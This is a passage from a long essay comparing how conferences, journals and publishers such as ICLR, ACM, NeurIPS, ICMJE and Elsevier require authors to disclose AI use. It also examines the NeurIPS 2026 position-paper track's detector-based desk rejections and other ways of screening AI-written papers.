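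Some of the other boundaries are stranger. Implementing a method nearly always means writing code, yet ICLR requires authors to report AI use for implementing methods and only recommends reporting it for writing code. Authors must disclose using a model to translate a paper they wrote in Portuguese, but not using one to draft sections in English from rough notes. This is hard to defend, because the extra duty falls on people who did their own writing in another language. The feedback category is also wide. Taken literally, the 2027 list would require authors to report any comments on their methods from a tool like Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which looks for unclear passages and technical gaps before submission. ICLR has offered authors a free check of one paper by that tool.

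In ICLR's model wording, authors list the required tasks for which they used AI, those for which they did not, and those that do not apply to their paper. Someone who wants to conceal AI help with a proof must therefore write a false sentence, whereas under a looser rule they could just leave it out. SODA's rule seems to have lacked this kind of detail. However, ICLR doesn't insist on its wording, so authors can still omit the list of tasks for which they did not use AI.

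Under ICLR's guidelines for authors, the statement is part of the anonymous paper, so reviewers can read it before they score the paper. ICLR does not specify who sees the answers in the submission form. The statements and the authors' names become public after the decisions.

### One statement written out

Suppose that three authors submit a paper on a new training algorithm to ICLR 2027. They could prove everything in their main theorem except Lemma 3, for which they had to show that an error term stays small. A language model suggested an inequality that does this. The model also wrote the first version of the code for the algorithm and the scripts that draw the graphs, and it corrected the English of the introduction. Their statement might read:

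> We used a language model for two tasks that we are required to report. It suggested the inequality that completes the proof of Lemma 3, after we had reduced the lemma to bounding one error term, and it wrote the first version of our algorithm's code. We did not use AI to develop the theory, formulate claims, write proofs, propose hypotheses, design or comment on the experiments, translate text, clean data or interpret results. The paper contains no synthetic data or qualitative analysis. We also used the model to write plotting scripts and correct the English of the introduction. Two of us proved the inequality independently. One of us compared the code with hand calculations on three small problems, and found and corrected a wrong step size. We take responsibility for the whole paper.

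The inequality is a key step of a proof and the code implements the method, so ICLR requires the authors to report both. Reporting the plotting scripts and the editing is optional. The authors could instead have written a shorter statement that is true: "We used AI for proofs, coding and editing."

But a reviewer can do much more with the long version. The reviewer could already check the inequality, since it is printed in the paper, but now also learns that it is the one step the authors could not find themselves. They may understand that step least well, so it is a good one to ask about during the discussion. The remark about the code is even more useful. Tests on three small problems turned up one error, and a reviewer may reasonably ask whether anyone has tested the code at the scale of the paper's experiments. Volunteering this takes some courage, because a reviewer could also hold the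 error against the authors.

Huiberts would probably still find the statement too short. It omits how many wrong inequalities the model suggested before the right one, which readers would need to know to judge how far to trust a model with such a task. It also doesn't name the model, because ICLR's wording has no place for a name. Authors who want to tie a disclosure to a particular lemma can use *mathAIdisclose*, a 2026 add-on by Maximilian Kaipel for the typesetting system LaTeX, available from CTAN. It prints the disclosure in footnotes or at the end of the paper, with references to the numbered results.

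### What journals tell the editor and the reviewers

Reviewers normally don't see the cover letter that authors send to a journal's editor, so it matters whether the journal asks authors to disclose AI use in the letter, the manuscript or both.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) added Section V, on AI, in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *A. Use of AI by Authors*, authors should disclose at submission whether they used tools such as chatbots or image generators to produce the work, and describe how in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the appropriate section of the manuscript. The general principles in ICMJE's *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* add that anyone who uses AI, including reviewers and editors, should name the tool and its purpose. According to ICMJE's *C. Editors’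 Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, editors should also ask authors directly about AI use and bear in mind that authors may not disclose it. ICMJE describes AI spell-checking as generally acceptable but doesn't exempt it from disclosure.

An editor who follows these recommendations should hear about every use if the authors are honest, but reviewers learn only what is in the manuscript they receive. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from an Indonesian university that publishes journals, has wording much like ICMJE's. It gives the acknowledgements as an example of where to mention help with writing, and the methods as an example of where to mention help with data collection, analysis or figures. If a double-blind journal left out the acknowledgements during review, reviewers would learn about AI in the analysis, but only the editor would learn about AI in the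 writing. This is close to the compromise in which reviewers read about AI only where it is part of the method, though ICMJE does not present it as a compromise.

The journal *Science* and its sister journals adopted a similar arrangement after first banning AI-written text. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported that they reversed the ban in November 2023. The new rules required authors to mention AI use in both the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and to give the details, including the full prompt, in the methods section. This told the editor about the AI use and let reviewers read the details.

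Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, requires authors to disclose their use of AI in the manuscript. Under its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, authors write a declaration immediately before the references, and Elsevier prints it with the article. Zhang (2026), writing for the publisher in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that readers, reviewers and editors should be able to understand where AI had a meaningful role. Basic checks of grammar and spelling need no declaration, but substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation do. AI features in assistive technology for disabled authors are exempt if they serve only accessibility. Authors describe AI use in the research itself, including code, in the methods section, with the model's name, version and developer. Under these rules, the training-algorithm paper would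 report the inequality and the code as part of its method, and might not have to mention the corrected English.

Elsevier's suggested declaration is rather weak. Authors fill in the name of the tool and the reason for using it, and the rest is fixed text confirming that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed". Elsevier wants authors to document the extent of their oversight, but this sentence is the same whether they checked every line or skimmed the result. A separate, more promising requirement is that authors should keep a record of their AI use, which may include prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and be able to show it to an editor who asks. Few reviewers would want to read hundreds of pages of logs, but an editor with a specific doubt could find the answer there.

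Since February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, has told authors to state which AI tool they used, and how, in the methods section or a similar one (COPE, 2023). Unlike ICMJE, it applies this rule to writing assistance as well as to images and data. Reviewers always receive the methods section, so they would learn about all of these uses.

COPE has since made the possible consequences more serious for authors who don't disclose AI use. It revised its guidelines on retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper, in August 2025, according to Journal Metrics, and ICMJE's *B. Scientific Misconduct* now refers editors to the 2025 version. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE recommends retracting papers that involve any form of misrepresentation, including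 undisclosed involvement of AI, fraud and fictitious authorship. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* gives the same account.

In context, this seems to cover only omissions that mislead readers about who did the work, though read literally it could include an author who forgot to mention a grammar tool. *Science Editor* also prints an unofficial workflow, based on the guidelines, that calls for a correction when an error is small, leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct. ICMJE more cautiously writes that nondisclosure may require corrective action and may count as misconduct "in some circumstances".

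Authors need to know exactly which uses of AI they have to report, because retraction is a possible penalty, but the rules disagree. An author need not disclose an AI grammar check at an Elsevier journal, but strictly must at a journal that follows ICMJE. At ICLR, the same author could have a model draft a whole introduction without disclosing it.

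## The view that only AI use in the research itself needs stating

Some venues leave writing out of their disclosure rules, which avoids most of these disputes about grammar tools and drafted introductions. Authors report what AI did in the research and may use any help they like with the text. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes CHI, FAccT and many other computing conferences, adopted this position in 2026, after three years of requiring authors to disclose generated text.

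### What ACM changed

ACM's earlier policy, approved in April 2023, let authors create content with tools such as ChatGPT if they fully disclosed this in the paper (ACM, 2023). Its sample sentence for the acknowledgements listed generated text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations. Authors who were unsure whether to mention a tool were supposed to mention it, but they didn't need to disclose spelling and grammar correction or translation.

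ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* tied how much detail authors had to disclose to how much material was generated. A few generated phrases or sentences called for a footnote and a general note in the acknowledgements. Whole sections called for an appendix with the tools, their versions, the prompts and any later editing. Authors who only used a tool to improve text they had already written did not have to disclose it. Some organisers were stricter. Asiacrypt, a cryptography conference, planned to generally follow ACM, but its *Policy on use of AI tools by authors* asked authors to acknowledge even AI grammar checks.

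FAccT dates ACM's new policy to May 2026, and *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the policy's main provisions. Authors who use AI to conduct research must describe the specific uses "in detail in the methods section". This covers study design, data creation and selection, coding, simulations, analysis and validation, and any code, datasets, charts or figures that bear directly on the conclusions. For help with writing, ACM "no longer requires the disclosure of information regarding the use of AI". All named authors are responsible for problematic content, whatever its source. If AI use damages a paper's integrity, ACM may reject the paper and impose further penalties, or retract it after publication.

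The old rule already exempted polishing, so the change concerns text that a model generated. According to CHI's *Papers* page for 2026, authors had to mark such text clearly, unless the model had only edited their own writing, and CHI would desk-reject papers that did not comply. CHI's *Papers* page for 2027 instead refers authors to ACM's policy. An author who had a model write the related-work section therefore risked desk rejection in September 2025 for not disclosing it, but no longer had to disclose it a year later.

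ACM still doesn't want papers that are mostly a model's work. HRI's *Authorship and Anonymization*, the 2027 guidelines of a conference on human–robot interaction, adds nothing to ACM's requirements, and it tells authors that a submission "must not be primarily the product of a tool's generative capabilities". ACM set the same condition under its 2023 policy, but the condition is now harder to enforce, because reviewers can hardly tell whether a paper meets it if they don't know how much of the text a model wrote.

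Individual conferences can also ask for more than ACM does, so an author can't assume that an ACM conference requires no statement about AI use in writing. FAccT bans generated text and requires a statement about AI use in writing even from authors who used none. CIKM's *Submission Policies and Information* for 2026 requires a section on generative AI in every submission, and ACM TRUST's *Call for Papers* for 2027 exempts such a section from the page limit.

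### A looser rule and a withdrawn exemption

NeurIPS asks for less disclosure in its main track than ACM does, although its separate track for position papers is much stricter about writing. It asks main-track authors to describe, in the section on the experimental setup, the agents or language models they used to implement their method if these are "an important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". NeurIPS gives the example of a paper about using a language model to guide a search. Authors need not document editing help or basic code assistance.

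The difference matters for ordinary research help. For the training-algorithm paper with the AI-suggested inequality in Lemma 3, ACM would want disclosure of the inequality, the code and, if the graphs bear on the conclusions, the plotting scripts, but not the corrected English. NeurIPS might not require the authors to report any of it, because the inequality isn't obviously part of implementing a method and they could describe the code as basic assistance, though that would be a stretch for a first version of the whole algorithm.

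NeurIPS's test also depends partly on what other researchers do. Once most groups let agents run their experiments, an agent is no longer a non-standard component, and authors have to mention it only if they consider it important. But a common tool can do as much damage to an experiment as an unusual one. The AI Scientist's workshop paper had overlapping training and test data, which would have been just as serious a flaw if every other paper at the workshop had come from the same system.

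Springer Nature, one of the largest journal publishers, used to have a narrower exemption, for copy-editing. Its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, still online in March 2026, did not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing". The term covered improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting its grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. A tool could change the wording but not create content on its own. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* contains a similar exemption, which includes making a text more concise.

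Springer Nature has since withdrawn its exemption. Its newer *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* tells authors they should declare AI copy-editing too. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a framework dated August, is less definite about light editing. It classes polishing as a low-risk use for which disclosure "enhances trust", but puts "extensive copy editing or writing support" in a middle category that calls for disclosure. Springer Nature was therefore asking for more disclosure of AI use in writing within a few months of ACM dropping it.

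### The case for leaving writing out

In the blog post *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, a general co-chair of RecSys 2027, ACM's conference on recommender systems, defends the change. The co-chair, who also builds systems to automate research and admits they aren't neutral, thinks most statements about AI use in writing are useless. A reader can't tell from "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing" whether the tool removed typos, rewrote every sentence or invented a citation.

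There is some evidence that statements are this thin. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles in which the few statements usually named the tool and affirmed the authors' responsibility, with little about what the AI had done. When 31 academics tried a structured form that Ahmetoglu and her co-authors had designed, their statements became more complete. But it's hard to see how a reviewer would use a complete account of polishing. A reviewer who learns that a model rewrote a paragraph still has to decide whether the paragraph is right.

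AI is also hard to avoid when writing. Word processors, translation programs and reference managers may all contain it, as the co-chair points out, and authors may not know when they are using it. Honest authors can easily break a rule that requires them to report every use, and their statements would mostly reflect how well they remember what they used.

The co-chair also argues that authors are responsible for their text, and can no more blame a language model for a false sentence than blame Excel or a confused co-author. Mandryk (2023), in *ACM Publications Policy*, explains that authors who should have known that their conduct was inappropriate could face a one-year publication ban and a letter to their dean, chair or supervisor. These penalties give authors a good reason to read what they submit. They do less for reviewers, who have already reviewed the paper before ACM penalises anyone,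 and they won't deter people like the SODA authors who had never read their own paper. Still, ACM's exemption wouldn't have covered that paper, because a model had written the proofs as well as the prose.

The co-chair would go further than ACM and end special disclosure for AI use in research too. He or she expects that researchers will one day find disclosing AI-written code as odd as disclosing the use of Python. When research relies heavily on AI, authors would instead publish logs of the whole process, including prompts, rejected comparisons, failed runs and discarded results. This is in one way a more demanding standard than ACM's, because the logs would contain much of what reviewers of experiments usually can't see.

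Authors may not meet a general duty to describe their method. The post itself mentions a survey of papers that used LensKit, a software toolkit for recommender-system experiments. In 63.6% of them, the researchers had not tuned their algorithms' settings or had not reported doing so, although poor tuning can distort a comparison. If authors leave out something this basic, a general duty probably won't get them to report what an AI agent did. For now, ACM's explicit list of research uses seems the safer rule.

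The post ends with a disclosure that an AI wrote most of it from a detailed prompt and a set of attached papers, and that the whole job took about an hour. The co-chair takes full responsibility for the content. This gives readers some reason to check the post's many figures against their sources, but no reason to think worse of its argument.

### When the wording changes the claim

Not all publishers accept that a model can change a paper's wording without changing its content, as the split between writing and research assumes. John Benjamins' *ai policy* requires authors to declare AI editing and rewriting, and warns that these may introduce errors or "changes in meaning and 'voice'". Springer Nature puts extensive copy-editing in its middle category because such uses may influence interpretation, framing or emphasis, but counts data cleaning as low-risk. This is nearly the reverse of ACM's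 view of which uses are risky.

Suppose a draft reports better accuracy on four of six datasets. Its authors ask a model to make the abstract more fluent, and the new version states that the method "consistently improves accuracy". They used no AI in the research, but the paper now contains a claim that the research doesn't support.

Defenders of the exemption can answer that the reviewers can see the results for all six datasets and object to the sentence, whoever wrote it. People also exaggerate in abstracts without AI. Disclosing that a model had polished the English wouldn't have helped the reviewers identify which sentence to doubt. The authors were responsible for catching the change.

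I find nothing wrong with this answer where the evidence is in the paper.

The argument is weaker for facts that only the authors know. If a model drafts the methods section from rough notes, it may wrongly add that two people labelled the data independently, because similar papers often include that statement. If the authors miss the error, reviewers can't find it by reading the paper. Yet under ACM's rule this counts as help with writing, so the authors don't have to disclose it.

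Claims about other people's papers are in between, since reviewers could check them but seldom have time to check them all. SIGCSE TS asks reviewers to consider checking some references in each paper, and treats invented ones as grounds for desk rejection. This can catch a fabricated source whether or not the authors disclosed using AI, but it doesn't catch a real source that the paper misdescribes.

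ACM's earlier guidance distinguished between kinds of model-written text. It called generating parts of a related-work section "fundamentally different" from generating new results or interpretations. The new exemption, as SIGCSE TS quotes it, makes no such distinction. A narrower exemption would probably work better, with authors disclosing help with writing only if a model drafted the account of what they did or what their results mean. This would add a sentence or two to those papers, and reviewers still wouldn't have to read statements about punctuation fixes.

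### Where reviewers can see the statement

ACM's 2023 policy caused a problem for double-blind conferences because its example put the disclosure in the acknowledgements, which many venues have authors remove before review. A paper could then comply with the policy once published, even though its reviewers never learned about the AI use.

The organisers of CHI 2026 threatened to desk-reject papers that did not clearly mark their use of a language model, but the conference's LaTeX template hid the acknowledgements in review mode. An author who followed ACM's example and put the disclosure there could have submitted a paper with no visible disclosure and risked rejection. CHI warned authors about the template and told them to make sure the disclosure was visible.

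The current rules mostly avoid the problem by moving the information elsewhere:

| Conference | Acknowledgements in the anonymous paper | AI use in the research | AI help with writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors leave them out | In the experimental setup, if important, original or non-standard | No statement needed for editing |
| CHI 2027 | Authors remove identifying details | In the methods section, under ACM's policy | No statement needed |
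| HRI 2027 | Authors remove names and institutions | In the methods section | No statement needed |
| FAccT 2027 | Authors leave them out | In the methods section, under ACM's policy | In a separate statement at the end |

A description of AI use in the methods section always reaches reviewers. The safest place for anything that doesn't fit there, such as help with writing that the authors want to mention, is a separate section at the end of the anonymous paper, as at FAccT. That is also the safest place to describe AI use in a mathematics paper that has no methods section. CHI and HRI would allow a note in the acknowledgements if it identified nobody, but a template might still hide it. A cover letter or submission form works only if the organisers pass the information on to reviewers.

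STM (2025), an association of academic publishers, recommends that publishers decide which permitted uses of AI authors must declare during submission, for example to editors and reviewers. Publishers need to settle this explicitly, because reviewers cannot consider a statement that first appears in the published article.

A visible statement can reveal who the authors are. If researchers name a model that only people at their company can use, reviewers will know where they work. HRI tells authors to write that they recruited participants from "a university campus" instead of naming the university. Authors could likewise write "an internal language model" until the paper is accepted. Reviewers would then know what the model did but not which model it was, so it would be harder for them to judge how far to trust its work.

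## The view that human reviewers should be sent only papers written by people

Disclosure rules can reasonably exempt AI-written text when reviewers can judge the research separately from the prose. But a position paper argues for a view about what researchers should do, so its reviewers are mostly judging the prose. NeurIPS has had a separate track for position papers since 2025, and for 2026 the track's chairs required that the papers be written by people. After the deadline, the chairs ran the submissions through an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a passage, and rejected almost a fifth of them without review.

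Some reviewers apply a similar rule on their own. Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University and Auyon Siddiq of UCLA maintain the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026), a public statement for reviewers who decline to review papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated.

### Who has to check the text

NeurIPS (2026) published the chairs' reasons in a blog post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. The chairs write that generated text is often slick but can stray far from what its authors meant, so reviewers have to check it if the authors haven't. They accept that a careful author could verify every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas. But when a paper reads as AI-written, a reviewer can't tell whether its authors took that care. It's also unclear who deserves the credit if the text is good.

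Hullman and Siddiq begin by observing that reviewers normally assume the authors chose each claim deliberately and are prepared to defend it. People who write a sentence themselves have at least had to decide to make that claim. If a model wrote it, the authors may have weighed the claim carefully or may never have noticed it. This argument would hold even if models made no more mistakes than people, because it concerns whether anyone chose the claim and is prepared to defend it.

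Both arguments are stronger when reviewers are scarce. In *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) reported that about 35% of the track's reviewers had been unresponsive the year before. The chairs had to find emergency reviewers, and decisions were delayed. The track then grew from nearly 700 submissions in 2025 to about 970. Jessica Hullman's *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* mentions reports that submissions to ACL, a conference on language processing, also rose, from about 10,000 in one cycle to more than 17,000 in the next.

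The commitment is milder than the NeurIPS rule in that Hullman and Siddiq don't want anyone to accept or reject a manuscript on evidence of AI writing alone. They claim only that reviewers, as volunteers, may choose where to spend their time. They ask reviewers to have reasonable grounds for thinking a text is AI-written but don't prescribe a method for recognising it, and they don't excuse reviewers who break confidentiality by uploading a manuscript to an outside detector. They want to push venues to find better assurance that authors are accountable before sending papers out for review.

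The pressure works best at journals, where an editor invites reviewers one by one and has to keep looking when they decline. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026), who edits a social science journal, describes an experience that might lead other reviewers to join. In two months, reputable journals sent him three largely AI-generated papers to review. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. When he wrote to the editors, they told him they would do nothing, and some said their publisher didn't allow them to enforce the rule. He is now much less likely to review for journals that send reviewers such papers. He identified the papers as AI-generated by their style, so his account relies on one experienced reader's judgement.

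### The rule and the authors' declaration

NeurIPS set out the rule in its call for position papers, which were due on 6 May 2026. Authors could use AI in the research behind a paper, but people had to write the paper itself and could use AI only to copy-edit it or make other "peripheral changes". When submitting, authors had to describe any use of AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. If an author or reviewer broke these promises, the chairs could desk-reject any work that person had submitted to the track.

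The rule is nearly the reverse of ACM's, which lets authors use a model to write the text but requires them to describe AI use in the research. Each rule makes some sense for its own kind of paper, because a model that words the description of an experiment badly doesn't change the experiment, while one that strengthens a premise in a philosophical argument changes the argument the authors are defending.

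### What the detector measures

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector. By default, it divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of flagged windows. A paper can therefore score 100% even if a person wrote some of its sentences, because Pangram flags whole windows.

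In the first run, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%, which the chairs found surprisingly high. Audits by Pangram and others had put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%, and only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 had been flagged as AI-generated. The chairs therefore ran the same test on other venues and years. Their table lists 971 submissions for the position track, and they don't explain the difference.

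| Papers | Number | At least 50% flagged | At least 90% flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

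The 2022 FAccT papers are the control group because they predate ChatGPT. None of the 159 scored 50% or higher, which is good evidence that Pangram doesn't simply react to argumentative academic prose, though its false-positive rate on such papers could still be as high as about 2%. The comparison with FAccT 2025 is less fair because the NeurIPS figures cover submissions, while the FAccT papers had passed review, and reviewers may have weeded out many AI-written ones.

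The two NeurIPS tracks are easier to compare. Scores rose steeply in both, so part of the increase reflects a general change in how researchers write. But position papers already scored far higher than dataset papers in 2025. A likely reason is that a model can produce an essay without anyone building a dataset or running an experiment.

### The chairs' own tests

If a long window contains one AI-written paragraph among several human ones, Pangram might flag all of it, so the chairs tried shorter windows of about 100 and 50 words. To see how much AI text these would miss, they had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average was 91%, and seven papers scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, the average fell to 61.8%, and none reached 90%.

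The chairs chose a window of 100 words, accepting that the detector would miss some generated papers so that its flags would be more reliable. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. About 290 papers were therefore in or out of the most suspicious group depending on how the software divided the text. The detector can still be useful, but a Pangram score means little without the window size.

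The chairs also tested which uses of AI trigger a flag. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and used GPT-5.5 on it in various ways. Proofreading and light copy-editing counted as clearly permissible. Heavy line editing, reorganising paragraphs, repeated rounds of human and AI revision, and translation counted as borderline. Writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, changing a passage's claims or reasoning, and generating a new passage that a person then lightly edited counted as clearly impermissible. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the clearly permissible ones. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

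These results are encouraging but, as the chairs acknowledge, come from only ten texts. If Pangram flags none of ten edited passages, its true error rate for that kind of editing could still be as high as 26%. Scattered errors would do little harm, since the chairs acted only on papers with at least half of their windows flagged, and usually 80%. The greater danger is that an author's style or permitted way of editing triggers the detector throughout a paper, and ten isolated passages can't show how often that happens.

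### Three submissions under the thresholds

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence about the authors:

| Windows flagged | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Desk rejection without appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author submitted several solo-authored papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or an author had another desk rejection | Desk rejection without appeal | 79 |
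| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or did not declare any use | Desk rejection without appeal | 22 |
| From 80% to just under 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors supply evidence | 123 |

In all, the chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, allowing no appeal "under standard circumstances", and asked the submitters of 123 others for evidence. The thresholds must refer to the 100-word windows, because more than 400 papers would have reached 90% with the default windows.

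Three invented papers, each 5,000 words long and so divided into 50 windows, show how this works.

The first paper argues that companies should publish the weights of their models. Pangram flags 46 of the paper's windows, or 92%. Its authors declared that they had used AI only to polish their English, but at this level the chairs reject a paper regardless of any declaration, and they allow no appeal.

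The second paper is about how to test medical chatbots. Pangram flags 42 of its windows (84%). The paper's two authors declared copy-editing and submitted nothing else, so they get a chance to show how they wrote it. If a single author had submitted the same text along with another solo-authored paper, the chairs would have rejected it without offering that chance.

The third paper calls for a ban on certain benchmarks. Pangram flags 27 of its 50 windows (54%), but the authors declared that they had used no AI, so the chairs reject it without appeal. If the authors had declared that they used AI for copy-editing, the chairs would have sent the paper to reviewers with the same score.

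Rules that rely on declarations need a penalty for lying, which is the rationale for treating the third paper more harshly than its score alone would justify. If the detector is right, its authors used AI and also made a false declaration. But if the detector is wrong, they told the truth, and the score is the only evidence against them. Authors who wrote every word themselves therefore faced the lowest threshold and had no appeal. If 300 teams truthfully declared that they had used no AI, a false positive rate of 0.1% would probably mean no wrongful rejections, while a rate of 2%, which the FAccT control group can't rule out, would mean six. Only 22 papers fell under this threshold, so hearing their authors would have taken the chairs little work.

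In another respect the thresholds were lenient. With 100-word windows, 62.3% of submissions (about 600 papers) had at least half of their windows flagged, and the chairs acted against 301 papers. Roughly 300 of those 600 papers therefore avoided these measures, as long as their authors had declared some use of AI. The chairs chose high thresholds to avoid punishing innocent authors, so reviewers still received many papers that a model may have largely written.

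### When the chairs look at the names

For the 79 papers in the second row of the table, the outcome depended partly on who the authors were. The chairs could see that one person had submitted several papers alone, or that a co-author had already had a paper rejected, but reviewers couldn't because the track used double-blind review.

The chairs used names to enforce a rule, not to judge the arguments, so this isn't the favouritism that double-blind review is meant to prevent. Names are also relevant to whether AI wrote a paper. Somebody who submits several solo-authored papers to one track within weeks has probably had help, and a detector's flag is more credible when there is independent reason to suspect AI writing.

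This pattern is weak evidence about any particular paper. A student or independent researcher who writes alone for lack of colleagues in the field, and submits two essays, would fit it. A co-author could also lose a paper because of what another author did in a different one. The chairs could have used the same facts to choose which papers to examine more closely, and still let the authors respond.

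### Proving that people wrote it

The authors of the other 123 papers had until 15 June 2026 to submit evidence or withdraw. The chairs asked for a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history, in which the authors had to mark three points:

- a version from before they used AI, showing that they had developed the content themselves
- the version immediately after the most substantial AI edits
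- the paper as submitted

They also had to compare these versions to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs would consider "well-motivated equivalents".

An author who wrote a full draft in an online editor, pasted it into a chatbot for polishing and then corrected the result could assemble an audit trail fairly easily. An author who worked from paper notes, or overwrote one file on a laptop, might have none, even if the work was legitimate. The call for papers had no instruction to keep earlier versions. The chairs expect audit trails to become standard, and requiring them is reasonable if a venue announces the requirement in advance.

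NeurIPS does not seem to have published the results of these appeals. NeurIPS (2026) repeated the figures of 178 and 123 in its June newsletter. The October newsletter, which NeurIPS (2026) posted on 8 November, has no items on the position track. The results of the appeals would be the best available check on the chairs' method. If most authors had documented their work convincingly, the detector would look unreliable for scores between 80% and 90%. Withdrawals by most authors would be harder to interpret, because innocent authors without a version history might withdraw too.

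### Writers the rule may treat unfairly

People who write in a second language have the most obvious complaint, because they gain most from AI editing and a detector may mistake their own prose, or a professional editor's, for AI writing. The risk depends heavily on the software. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) found false positive rates from 0% to 100% among 13 detectors on human-written texts from an editing service for non-native authors.

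The chairs can reply that they permitted copy-editing and that their tests covered translation. They can also cite *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), in which Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. But the translation test used published FAccT papers, not drafts by researchers who struggle with English. Translation was also a borderline case under the rule, so a researcher who works out an argument in Korean and has a model translate it couldn't be sure of complying, despite having done all the work the chairs care about. An explicit exemption for translation, with the original text as proof, would largely solve this problem.

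Careful users of AI also object that someone who dictates a detailed argument to a model and then checks every sentence may understand the paper better than a hurried author who typed it unaided. The chairs don't deny this, but they answer that they often can't distinguish careful users from careless ones, and that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of finding out. They also think the community gains too little from having a model write the final text to justify that work.

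That last claim goes too far, because a clearer text benefits its readers, and some good arguments might otherwise never be written up. The point about workload is stronger. A venue with too few reviewers can't investigate how hundreds of authors worked, and authors can keep records much more easily than chairs can reconstruct what happened. This justifies asking authors for evidence, but not refusing to look at it, as the chairs did with the 178 papers they rejected outright.

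Detectors also change how authors behave. Hullman co-maintains the commitment but argues that people can game any automated policy that decides which papers get attention. An author can avoid a Pangram flag without writing the paper personally. For papers from 2023 to 2025, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that rewriting AI-written texts to sound more human raised the share Pangram missed from 13.5% to 96.6%. A known threshold may therefore mainly catch authors who don't try to hide their use of AI.

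### Judging the prose, ignoring it or asking the author

Munger thinks journals could reasonably use Pangram for now, but he also proposes that editors, without using a detector or mentioning AI, desk-reject papers for bad writing. By his rough estimate, getting a paper reviewed takes twenty times as long as desk-rejecting it. His approach would avoid false accusations and wouldn't penalize authors who use AI well. But editors can also misjudge writing, and non-native writers could suffer from this too. The approach also wouldn't stop fluent papers that their authors haven't checked, which worry the NeurIPS chairs most.

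*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same diagnosis. It argues that polished prose used to be a sign of months of work but AI has made it easy to produce, so reviewers should mostly disregard the writing. That could suit a paper whose value lies in its data or code, but it's hard to apply to a position paper, because reviewers can't assess an argument without looking closely at how its author states it.

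A more direct test is to ask the authors about their paper. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected and invited their authors to a conversation. One team withdrew, one author was too busy and another didn't turn up. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors. In three cases, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. The journal rejected all ten papers.

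Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the trial doesn't show how common such authors are. But a conversation tests whether somebody understands the paper and will defend it, which is what the chairs and Hullman want to know. Somebody who used AI carefully could pass. An interview takes much more of an editor's time than running software, and it may be harder for authors who speak English poorly. Still, 123 short calls for the disputed NeurIPS papers wouldn't have been an unreasonable burden for a team of chairs.

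### A separate venue for AI-authored work

If human reviewers don't want AI-written papers, authors could send them elsewhere. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, organised the first conference designed for such papers and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). It took place online on 22 October 2025, and more than 1,800 people registered.

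Agents4Science reversed the usual rule on authorship by requiring an AI system to be the first author and to contribute substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the research. People could be co-authors. The conference's guidelines excluded papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by people. Papers went through a single round of review, with no reply from the authors, and the organisers made all reviews public. Authors could still submit the same work elsewhere.

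Authors also had to report how much AI had contributed to the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. For each, they chose one of four categories, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. This is much more informative than a general statement that they used AI, although the percentages are the authors' own estimates and there is no agreed way to calculate them.

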